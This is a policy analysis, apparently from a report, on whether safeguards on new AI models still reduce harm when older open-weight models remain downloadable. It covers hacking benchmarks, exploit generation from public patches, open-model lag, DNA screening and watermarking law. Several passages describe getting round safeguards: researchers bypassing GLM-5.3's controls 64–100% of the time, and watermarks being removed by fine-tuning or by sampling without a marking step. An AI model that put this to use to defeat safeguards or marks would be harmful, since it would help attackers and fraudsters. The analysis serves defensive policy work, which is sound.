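Experts can also use models other than chatbots. Evo 2 is an openly released model trained on the genomes of many species instead of on text. In September 2025, scientists announced that they had used it to design viruses that infect bacteria and had made working examples in the laboratory. The viruses were harmless to people, and a novice without the scientists' training would have got little from the model. But a group with that training can already download Evo 2, and stricter refusals in next year's chatbots would not change what the group can do with it.

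## Whether old models grow more or less dangerous

What people can do with a downloaded model changes over time, even though its weights stay the same. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, a model released in August 2026, to attack the Firefox browser, and the attacks worked even on Firefox versions released after the model. On 27 October, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, shipped an update that stopped them.

Old models become more powerful as people train them further, connect them to better software and run them on cheaper machines. They lose some of that power as defenders fix the weaknesses they exploit, and can lose much of it against software that is kept up to date. Almost none of the human body's weaknesses can be fixed this way, so an old model that could help make a pathogen would stay dangerous for much longer. Developers also keep publishing stronger open-weight models, by most estimates three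 to seven months after hosted models reach the same level.

### Further training of the same base model

Post-training covers fine-tuning and any other training that a developer adds to a finished base model. Z.ai's Hugging Face page for its model, *GLM-5.3*, explains that the company used the same base model as for GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, and that every gain came from post-training. The two models therefore show how much further training can add:

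| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws in software), score | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks), score | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym (the same skill), tasks solved out of 869 in six hours each | 39 | 130 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (long tasks at a command line), score | 4.6 | 28.3 |

GLM-5.2 was already good at finding flaws, and the extra training mostly improved its ability to use them. Z.ai writes that this ability developed faster than it expected. The company had set out to build a stronger coding agent, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

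Further training could lower the ceiling substantially. The best hosted model in Z.ai's comparison solved 293 of the ExploitGym tasks. If success on these tasks matched success in real attacks, GLM-5.2 would succeed 13% as often as that model, and GLM-5.3 would succeed 44% as often. If nine in ten blocked attackers switched to the open-weight model and u were 1, the ceiling would fall from 88% with GLM-5.2 to 60% with GLM-5.3. Real targets differ from test tasks, so these percentages only indicate how much further training might matter.

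Anyone can try to retrain the published GLM-5.2, but outsiders lack advantages that Z.ai had. They would need suitable training tasks and enough computers to handle about 750 billion weights. A state agency or a large company could probably do this, but a lone criminal would have to rely on someone else publishing a retrained model that he could download.

Small improvements can cost much less. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the techniques then available, including fine-tuning, better prompts, tools such as web browsers, and software that picks the best of several answers. It expressed each gain as the extra training computation that would have produced it. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning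 typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, so 1% of that would be 21,000 chip-hours, or less than four months on eight chips. A technique worth a fivefold increase in training compute would improve the model as much as another 8.4 million chip-hours of training. But Davidson and colleagues compared published results on particular benchmarks and did not run experiments, so a gain on one task may not carry over to another. Developers now also build many such techniques into their models before release, which leaves less for outsiders to add.

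### Better tools and more attempts

Users can also get more out of a model without training it. Mozilla reports in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that AI suddenly became much more useful for finding bugs in Firefox because the models had improved and because its engineers had become far better at steering them, running them at scale and filtering out false alarms. Mozilla does not estimate how much each contributed. The engineers' methods would presumably help with other capable models too, including ones people have already downloaded.

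Access to current information makes up for much of what an old model doesn't know. In the Firefox experiment, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a particular version of the browser, a few simple tools and everything that was public on the day that version came out. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German account of the work, explains that Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them to users, and labels them as ordinary improvements. Epoch AI told the model to look for fixes that users did not have yet. According to the account, the model recognised which changes concerned security, chose the flaws to use and built the attack without further help.

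GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop, according to the Russian report *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), and about $1,000 of computing, according to *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). GLM-5.3 read Mozilla's fixes as they appeared. It could not have learned about them in training, because Mozilla had not written them when the model was trained.

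Another way to get more from the same weights is to let the model work for longer. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that in tests by Lyptus Research, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a person 3.1 hours when it had a budget of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it had ten million. GPT-5.3 Codex is a hosted model, but open-weight models can use extra computation in the same way, and no provider can limit how much their users give them.

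Repeated attempts would also change the earlier example of the well-defended company network, where an attacker had a 30% chance of success with a new model and a 2% chance with an old one, and the ceiling was 94%. If every attacker can try ten times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises to 97% with the new model (1 − 0.7^10) and 18% with the old one (1 − 0.98^10), and the ceiling falls to 83%. With 35 attempts, an attacker almost always succeeds with the new model and succeeds 51% of the time with the old one, and the ceiling falls to 54%.

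Real attempts are not independent, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will tend to fail at the same point every time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found something like this when it tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated company network, using a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, despite a budget of 100 million tokens per run. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Better surrounding software might have helped with a planning problem, but a missing skill would probably have required more training.

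The Z.ai figures also suggest that training matters more than extra time. Raising the time limit on ExploitGym from two hours to six increased the number of tasks GLM-5.2 solved from 29 to 39. After the additional post-training, the same base model solved 105 tasks in two hours.

Extra attempts cost little with some open-weight models. At advertised prices, a full run on AISI's network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run the DeepSeek model 71 times for the price of one Opus 4.6 run, though it got less far on each attempt. People can also run open-weight models on their own hardware. *a year to fix security*, by the software developer jyn, argues that just about anyone with "a bit of savings" can keep GLM 5.3-flash, a model in the same family as GLM-5.3, running day and night.

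Falling hardware prices matter most for models that are already capable enough but too large for most people to run. They don't help a small model do a task that is beyond its abilities. It is unknown how much outsiders could improve a model like gpt-oss-20b, but a model with respectable overall scores can still fall well short on some abilities. In July 2026, American and British government testers gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 the 41 tasks in ExploitBench. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe result, running arbitrary code on the target. The best hosted models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average.

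### What software updates take away

The attacks on Firefox combined flaws that Mozilla had already publicly fixed with one unpublished flaw. The unpublished flaw let an attacker escape the sandbox, the isolated process in which a browser runs a web page. GLM-5.3 rediscovered it for each of the six versions. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159, so none of the six attacks would work on a computer with that update. The model can look for other flaws, but each repair reduces the number left to find.

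Defenders hope that the supply of flaws will run low. Mozilla explains in *The zero-days are numbered* that attackers have had the advantage until now because they need only one weakness, while defenders must cover a very large amount of code. But that code is finite, and defenders with strong models can now search it much faster. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Anthropic also gave other trusted defenders access, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) puts the total number of vulnerabilities found in critical software at more than 10,000.

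An old model may still help attackers after defenders have searched their software thoroughly with a stronger one. It should become nearly useless if it can find only flaws that the stronger model has already found. But in the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 found a usable unpublished flaw months after Mozilla's big search with Mythos. Mozilla may have missed the flaw in April, or programmers may have introduced it later. Either way, defenders would have had to keep searching to find it.

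The same model did much worse against Google's Chrome. Epoch AI spent around $100,000 trying to reproduce the attack and failed, whereas each success against Firefox had cost about $1,000. Stronger models may succeed, but the difference shows how much the danger from a fixed set of weights can depend on the target.

Fixing a flaw can also make an old model more dangerous for a while. An attacker can compare the code before and after a fix, work out what was wrong, and attack people who haven't installed the fix. This used to take scarce expertise. In tests by Anthropic, Mythos Preview built 8 working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also used 21 Windows fixes to build 8 attacks that gave full control of a machine, even though Microsoft doesn't publish that source code. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* reports that the first Firefox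 attack was ready within an hour of the fix becoming public, 18 days before users could install the fix.

With an 18-day wait, an attacker who needs 12 to 48 hours has at least 16 days in which every up-to-date user is exposed. If Mozilla cut the wait to three days, the attacker would have 1 to 2.5 days. Epoch AI therefore urges software companies to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them. According to the Russian report, Epoch AI also advises against fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them into a single attack.

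Many organisations install updates late or never, so old models will probably stay useful for attacking them for years. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Both seem right, because a defence is easy to spread once it exists, but only to organisations that can install it.

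### Ageing knowledge and detection

An old model has no information about anything newer than its training data, such as a bank's new app, a recent change in the law or the latest version of a program. This is a small obstacle to a fraudster using gpt-oss-20b, who can paste the bank's latest newsletter into his request, and hardly any obstacle to someone who has connected a model to a search engine. It mainly affects casual users who expect the model to have all the information they need. Outdated information hinders image abuse even less than fraud, because a model doesn't need recent news to make a sexual picture of somebody.

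Detecting an old model's output should in principle get easier with time. Because the model stays the same, a mail service or a social network can collect thousands of samples and train software to recognise patterns in them. But users can remove those patterns by fine-tuning the model, asking for a different style or passing the result through a second model. There is much less evidence that detection reduces the danger from old models than that software updates do. Detecting an abusive image also does little for the victim if people have already seen it.

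### Defences that work whichever model the attacker used

A patched browser resists an attack whether it comes from GLM-5.3, a modified copy of it or an unreleased model. Updates are therefore especially valuable where old models have caught up with new ones.

In the earlier example of 1,000 network attackers, if the old model now succeeds 30% of the time, as the new one does, 300 attackers break in without any control. A perfect control on new models prevents only 30 of those break-ins, because nine in ten attackers switch to the old model and do just as well. If the company instead repairs enough flaws to halve every attacker's chance of success, it prevents 150 break-ins, five times as many as the control. The repairs don't change the ceiling, though, because they reduce pS and pF in the same proportion.

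Governments have begun to reason this way. According to Lawfare, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) has called on organisations to prepare because it is no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. AISI draws a similar conclusion from its tests of open-weight models and repeats the National Cyber Security Centre's advice to invest in basic security and AI-assisted defence.

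DNA-synthesis screening applies the same principle to biology. Commercial suppliers that make custom DNA for laboratories can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. The check works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a new chatbot, an old open-weight model or a textbook. Petropoulos and colleagues want more rigorous screening because AI makes expert knowledge easier to get, while the physical material still has to be obtained. They also want specialist bodies, such as the scientific advisers to the international chemical weapons watchdog, to work with AI safety institutes so that each learns early about the other's concerns.

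Screening can't stop an order placed with a supplier that doesn't screen, may miss a dangerous sequence that somebody has altered enough, and doesn't hinder a group that already has a sample of the pathogen. It would probably do the most against people with little training and few contacts, who depend on ordinary suppliers. A helpful chatbot might also benefit these people most, so screening and model safeguards protect against much the same people, but only screening still works after they have downloaded a model.

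### Why biology has no equivalent of a patch

A Firefox update arrives over the internet and fixes the flaw, which stays fixed unless someone reintroduces it. The closest equivalent for people's bodies is a vaccine, but scientists have to develop and test one for each pathogen, factories have to produce it, and health workers have to give it to people one at a time. Even after vaccination, protection can fade and the pathogen can change.

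Instructions for attacking Firefox 158 lost most of their value within weeks, but correct instructions for growing a dangerous virus would be useful for decades because the virus and human cells would change little. Further training, better tools and cheaper hardware could also make an old model better at giving such instructions. Screening and stockpiles of medicine can reduce the danger, but they have to remain effective indefinitely against every model that people have kept.

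This means a mistake in releasing a biology model matters for longer than a mistake in releasing a hacking model, though it is still unsettled whether any developer has made such a mistake.

### How quickly stronger open-weight models arrive

Even if nobody improved old models, the stock of released models would become more capable because developers keep adding to it. The open-model lag is the time between a frontier model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it.

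The newest estimate is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026). He measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released it on 4 November. The lag of the best open-weight model grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better one.

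Other researchers get different figures, partly because they test different things. Epoch AI compares general ability on its own index and averages the lag over several months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged which closed models GLM-5.2 most resembled. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks only at hacking, as do AISI and Lyptus Research. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

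| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| The Decoder | Hacking, length of task (Lyptus Research) | 5.7 months |
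| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between results on public and private benchmarks suggests that the shorter estimates may understate how far open-weight models lag. Developers can train models, deliberately or by accident, to do well on questions they have seen, which raises scores without making the models equally good at unfamiliar work. The gap also tends to be larger on long tasks than on short ones. AISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind on individual hacking skills and almost seven months behind on complete attacks, though it had fewer complete attacks to compare and regards that result as weaker evidence.

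AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. All these comparisons also count time from when a closed model becomes available or is announced, but its developer may have had the ability privately for some time before that, as Raschka points out.

The lag has no clear trend. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from six to ten months for most of 2025 to four to seven months in mid-2026. Epoch AI's estimate for general ability grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. In mid-2026 the AI company Doubleword reported, with some amusement, that a straight line through the shrinking gap on one popular index would reach zero around 3 December 2026 (*Prediction*, 2026). On that day, Raschka found a lag of three months using a related index.

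None of these figures measures biology or image abuse, and AISI warns against applying its results to anything except hacking. Even in hacking, models with the same score can differ in some abilities. Fasano and colleagues treat GLM-5.3 as the arrival of the kind of ability that Mythos Preview had shown five months earlier. Barry's estimate, if it counts back from the model's release in August, puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stressing the danger, but the two findings are compatible because GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks, as Mythos can, though it succeeds less often.

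Safeguards do not necessarily improve as models become more capable. On 14 August Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues later used simple techniques to get past those controls between 64% and 100% of the time.

If a control takes effect in December 2026, the stock of released models will therefore be stronger by the summer than on the control's first day. If the control applies only to hosted models, open-weight models will probably match most of what those hosted models can do now within about half a year. For the network attackers, that would lower the ceiling from 94% towards 10%, unless the company had repaired its network by then. If the control also applies to new open-weight models, and developers everywhere comply,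 the stock will stop growing. Users could still improve the models they already have, as Z.ai did with the base model of GLM-5.2, but they would have to do the work themselves.

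## Watermarking mandates when old models leave no mark

Requiring AI output to carry a hidden mark can help people recognise a fake, but it can't stop anyone from making one. Old models weaken such a rule because they keep producing unmarked output. A picture without a mark might be a photograph or come from a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Watermarking mandates are aimed at deception, such as a forged photograph sent to an insurer, a cloned voice on a phone call or an invented news report. Marking helps much less with sexual images made without consent, because these hurt the person shown even when everyone knows they are fake.

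### How software marks pictures and text

The simplest mark is metadata, information stored in the file alongside the picture. It can record that AI made the picture, and a digital signature can reveal any later change to that record. But metadata is easy to lose, because a screenshot copies the picture without it.

A watermark is harder to separate from the content. In a simple scheme for images, software uses a secret key to generate a pattern of pluses and minuses, one for each pixel. It then brightens the pixels under a plus and darkens those under a minus, by amounts too small for a viewer to see. A detector with the same key adds up the brightness under the pluses and subtracts the total under the minuses. In an ordinary image the two sums nearly cancel. In a marked image, a million tiny changes all push the result in the same direction, which produces a clear signal. Cropping or rotating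 the image moves the pixels out of line with the pattern, so practical schemes need ways to correct for that.

The usual way to watermark text is to influence the choice of words. A language model writes one token at a time. For each position, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and separate sampling software then picks one. To add a watermark, the software uses a secret key to put, say, a quarter of the tokens on a "green list" and makes those tokens more likely. The list changes from one position to the next. An unmarked text of 200 tokens would contain about 50 green ones. If a text contains 80, somebody with the key can be fairly sure that it is marked, because fewer than one unmarked text in 100,000 would contain that many by chance.

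The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) states that no single marking method is reliable enough for most content. It asks AI companies to put both signed metadata and a watermark on images, audio and video. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. A fake bank e-mail can easily be shorter than that, so a provider could follow the code and still leave it unmarked.

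In all these schemes, software outside the weights can add the mark. But Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that anyone who has the weights also controls the sampling and can pick tokens directly from the model's probabilities. Someone with gpt-oss-20b on a laptop can therefore avoid this kind of watermark by running the model in a program that has no marking step.

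### Marks built into the weights

To mark the output of an open-weight model, a developer would have to alter the weights so that the model's own probabilities favour the hidden pattern. Gloaguen and colleagues say that such a mark should not noticeably worsen the text, should survive edits to the text, and should be hard to notice without the key. They add that it should be durable, meaning that it also survives changes to the model. Users constantly compress, merge and further train open-weight models, and Hugging Face hosted almost 200,000 such altered versions when the study came out.

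Forgery matters less for the watermarks of open-weight models than for those of hosted models. An outsider who can imitate a hosted provider's mark can make harmful text look as though the provider's service wrote it. But anyone can get an open-weight model to write harmful text with a genuine mark, so readers could never infer from the mark that the developer had any control over what the text said.

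Developers can build a mark into a model in two main ways. They can train the model to imitate text that already has a green-list watermark, or they can add a little random noise to some of the weights and keep a record of the noise as the key. With the noise method, a detector checks whether a text correlates with the recorded noise more than chance would explain.

Gloaguen and colleagues put both kinds of mark into Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and then made changes to the model that users commonly make. They generated 100 passages of 200 tokens with each version. The table shows the share of passages detected as marked, with the detector set to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked text.

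| Change to the marked model | Green-list mark | Noise mark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Setting half the weights to zero | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on maths | 55% | 66% |
| 500 steps of full fine-tuning on general web text | 35% | 48% |
| 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on general web text | 22% | 29% |

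Compression hardly affected the marks, but a short run of ordinary fine-tuning on general text, with no attempt to remove them, made them useless for most passages. With another scheme, the detector flagged only 9% of passages after 500 steps, barely above the 5% it would flag if there were no mark. Each figure comes from only 100 passages, so differences of a few points mean little, but the drop after fine-tuning is far too large to be chance.

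The watermarks lasted longer when the extra training covered only maths, but they faded more in mathematical text than in other text. By the same logic, a fraudster who trained a model on real bank messages would probably weaken the watermark most in the kind of text he wanted to send.

More thorough training made the mark somewhat more durable in a test on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. Gloaguen and colleagues trained the mark in with about 9 billion tokens of text instead of 40 million, and after 2,500 steps of general fine-tuning the detector recognised 84% of passages instead of 73%. Doing the same for a large model would be expensive. In *MarkTune*, Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) extended the noise method by rewarding the model during training for producing a stronger mark while still writing well. They report that the mark held up under the attacks they tried on two open-weight models.

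If that result survives more determined attackers, future open-weight models could carry useful marks, though existing copies would still have none.

### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read, and to make a detection method available. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. The final text of an amendment (Council of the EU, 2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026. The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to the law firm Cooley.

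Old systems therefore got four extra months but no permanent exemption. The Act is more lenient with old "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Most are exempt from the high-risk rules if they were on the market before those rules applied, unless their design changes significantly.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says national authorities will do most of the enforcement, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. It also says nobody has to go back and label content from before 2 August 2026. Even if everyone complies from now on, several years' worth of unmarked synthetic pictures and text will stay in circulation.

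Open-weight models mostly fall outside the duty because the Act distinguishes systems from models. A chatbot or an image app is a system, while a set of downloadable weights is a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not legally binding, say that an open-source licence does not exempt the provider of a complete system. But a developer who publishes only a component, such as a model, has no duty to mark anything. The Commission encourages such developers to build in marks where feasible and proportionate.

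The first draft of the EU's code, in December 2025, suggested that developers of open-weight models should encode marks in the weights during training, as Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) reports. The final version, by Bontcheva and colleagues, only encourages developers to watermark at the model level. Signatories must normally forbid users to remove metadata, but for an open-source release they need only say in the documentation that users should not remove it.

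I think the softer wording gave up a real chance to mark what casual users make with future models. Built-in marks fail when people retrain a model, but they survive compression, and many casual users only download and run a compressed copy. A firm requirement could have marked much of those users' output.

### When nobody maintains the model

Suppose a developer published an image model in 2022 and has since abandoned it. Whether anyone has to mark its pictures depends on how people use it.

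A company that runs the model on a website and sells pictures to European customers is offering a system under its own name, so the European Commission treats it as a provider. The company must therefore mark the pictures, even though somebody else trained the model years earlier. The rule also covers companies outside the EU, although unforeseeable or unauthorised use of their output in Europe does not by itself bring them under it.

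A volunteer who uploads another copy of the weights apparently has no duty to watermark, because he has published only a component. The same applies to someone who runs the model privately, because he doesn't offer the system to anyone. If his use is purely personal, he is also exempt from the separate duty to label deepfakes visibly, even when he posts them on social media.

A habitual fraudster would not qualify for that exemption, because the guidelines count any activity that regularly earns money as professional. He would therefore have to label his deepfakes, but he won't. The duty doesn't cover his fake bank e-mail, since it applies to text only when somebody publishes it to inform the public about matters of public interest.

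EU law applies to an old model only through the businesses that build services on it, so nobody has to do anything about the abandoned weights themselves.

Under the code, a signatory that closes down must give its detector to the authorities so that they can still read its marks on old content. For unmarked content, investigators would need forensic software, which looks for traces that generators leave by accident, but Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider this mature enough to meet the legal standard.

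California and China put some responsibility on other companies. California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025, requires providers with more than a million monthly users to mark the images, video and audio their systems generate. From 1 January 2027 it also forbids sites that offer model weights for download from knowingly providing a generative system that doesn't add the required marks. This seems to be the only one of the three sets of rules that could cover an abandoned model's files. If regulators apply it to old weights, Hugging Face might have to withdraw its copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in California, though much depends on how "knowingly" is interpreted.

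China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, apply to online services rather than model weights, but they require platforms to check the files users upload. If a file has no mark and its uploader has declared nothing, a platform that finds other traces of AI must label it as suspected synthetic content. A picture from an old model could therefore still get a label when somebody posts it, if the platform detects those traces. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, the EU only encourages platforms to preserve marks and help people detect synthetic content.

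### How much a missing mark proves

People may come to treat an unmarked picture as genuine. How safe that is depends on what share of synthetic items have a mark. Let q be the share of all items that are synthetic, and m the share of synthetic items with a mark that a detector can find. If no authentic item has a mark, then:

chance that an unmarked item is synthetic = q(1 − m) / (q(1 − m) + 1 − q)

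Suppose 300 of 1,000 pictures are synthetic and 80% of those have marks. That leaves 60 unmarked synthetic pictures and 700 authentic ones, so the probability that an unmarked picture is synthetic is 60/760, or about 8%. If only 20% of the synthetic pictures have marks, 240 are unmarked and the probability rises to 240/940, or about 26%.

| Share of synthetic items with a mark | Chance that an unmarked item is synthetic |
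|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 95% | 2% |

The chance was 30% before checking for a mark, so a missing mark provides almost no evidence when marking rates are low. Nobody yet knows which row is closest to reality under the EU's rule, which has covered existing systems only since 2 December 2026.

These averages make watermarks look more useful against deliberate deception than they are, because people who intend to deceive choose generators that leave no mark, or remove the mark afterwards. In the case where 80% of synthetic pictures have marks, suppose that 30 of the 300 synthetic pictures are meant to deceive and none of those 30 has a mark. They make up 3% of all 1,000 pictures, but nearly 4% of the 760 unmarked ones. The absence of a mark therefore lowers the chance that a picture is synthetic from 30% to 8%, but slightly raises the chance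 that it is a deliberate fake.

The problem gets worse where fakes are common and nearly all of them are deliberate. If 30% of the damage photographs for one type of insurance claim were synthetic, and only 5% of those were marked, an unmarked photograph would still have a 29% chance of being synthetic. If assessors checked unmarked photographs less carefully, fraudsters could plan around that by submitting fakes without marks.

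Finding a mark is much stronger evidence, though in text it can mislead too. If 240 of 1,000 texts have a mark, a detector matching the best in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests would detect about 238 of them. At the same setting, it would also flag 35 of the 700 human-written texts, so about one in eight flagged texts would be human work. A stricter setting would flag fewer human-written texts but miss more marks. Because text watermarks are less reliable, the EU's code lets companies restrict detector access to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and regulators.

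### Everyday content and signed recordings

A mandate can still label most of what people make with AI. Somebody who asks an image app for a birthday card has no reason to look for an old model to avoid a mark they'll never notice. If the large hosted services comply, their marks could help a search engine filter its results or a newspaper check a picture sent in by a reader. A mark on a picture is just as informative however many unmarked models exist.

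Marks could also catch careless deceivers. A traveller seeking a refund from an airline might ask a chatbot for a picture of a broken suitcase without considering that the image will be marked as AI-generated. If only one in ten such people switched to an old model, the ceiling would be about 91%, as in the earlier example of casual image abusers. For professional forgers, who would readily switch, it would be closer to 20%. Both figures assume that the airline checks for a mark and that the mark is still there, so the actual benefit would be lower.

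The alternative is to mark authentic material. When a camera or phone makes a recording, it can compute a hash of the recording and sign the hash with a secret key stored in the device. Anyone can then use a matching public key to check that the recording came from such a device and that nobody has altered it since. An old image model can produce a convincing photograph, but no image model, old or new, can produce the camera's signature.

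The technical basis for this already exists in C2PA, an open format for signed metadata. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, discusses how publishers can use it to attach information to their pictures. The European Commission accepts methods that prove where content came from as one way to comply with Article 50(2), but doesn't require AI providers to keep a full history of each item. California's amended law goes further on cameras, requiring manufacturers to let users embed a mark of origin in recordings made on devices first produced for sale there from 2028.

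Suppose that, in the example where only 20% of synthetic pictures had marks, cameras had signed 420 of the 700 authentic pictures. People could trust those 420 however many unmarked fakes were in circulation. The remaining unmarked, unsigned pictures would consist of 240 synthetic and 280 authentic ones, so each would have a 46% chance of being synthetic, up from 26%. This would help a newspaper decide what needs further checks, but it would also cast more doubt on pictures from a witness whose old phone can't sign them, or who removed the signature for fear of being traced.

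A signature also doesn't prove that a photograph shows a real scene. Someone can display a fake on a good screen and photograph it with a signing camera, which will correctly certify that it took the photograph. Signatures also depend on keeping the signing key secret. The EU's code relaxes its rule on secure signatures for AI that runs on a user's own machine, because there may be no safe place to keep a key there. Camera makers need protected hardware for the same reason.

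Old cameras limit signing in somewhat the same way that old models limit watermarks, since billions of devices in use will never sign a picture. But a photographer who wants people to believe her pictures has a reason to replace a camera that can't sign them, while a forger has good reason to keep an old model that leaves no mark. A bank that fraudsters impersonate by e-mail also has a reason to sign its own messages, and a mail service can check the signature without working out which model, if any, wrote the text.

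## Where controls on only the newest models still matter

Controls on new models can still prevent a great deal of harm if old models can't do the task, if most people misusing a product wouldn't bother to switch to another, or if the danger comes from the new model's own behaviour. By contrast, better refusals in next year's chatbots will do little to stop a fraudster who already has gpt-oss-20b. New controls can also give defenders a few months to prepare. A developer can leave dangerous knowledge out of a new open-weight model, although that helps only until somebody publishes a comparable model that includes it.

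### Attacks that old models cannot carry out

AISI's hardest test of hacking ability is a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and followed many of the practices that experts recommend to real companies. In its earlier networks, AISI had planted a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy has none. On 1 December 2026 it published results for three OpenAI models:

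| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this in its earlier networks.

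AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the testers switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The results therefore show what the safeguards need to prevent rather than what an ordinary customer can do. Nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so a real network of this kind might be harder to break into.

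All three models are hosted, and AISI has not yet reported how an open-weight model does on Zero Energy. Open-weight models trail in hacking by roughly four to seven months, so GPT-5.6 Sol is a reasonable stand-in for the best of them. If so, pS/pF is close to zero for this kind of attack, and the ceiling is close to 100% even if every blocked attacker switches to an old model. If the best old model succeeded once in ten runs and nine in ten attackers switched, the ceiling would still be 91%. It would fall to 41% if each attacker who switched could make ten independent attempts.

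Tests of separate skills would have suggested a much smaller gap between the models. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of short, self-contained network attack tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 94%. With a pS/pF of 0.94, and nine in ten attackers switching, the ceiling would be only 15%. But a small lead on single tasks can become a very large one over a complete intrusion, because an intrusion has many steps and one failure can end it. A model that succeeds at each step 94% of the time gets through 30 steps in a row only 16% of the time (0.94^30).

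Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. For the best-defended organisations, pF may therefore still be near zero, in which case a control on the model has almost no successful attacks to prevent yet. Such a control probably most helps organisations whose defences can stop an old model but not a new one.

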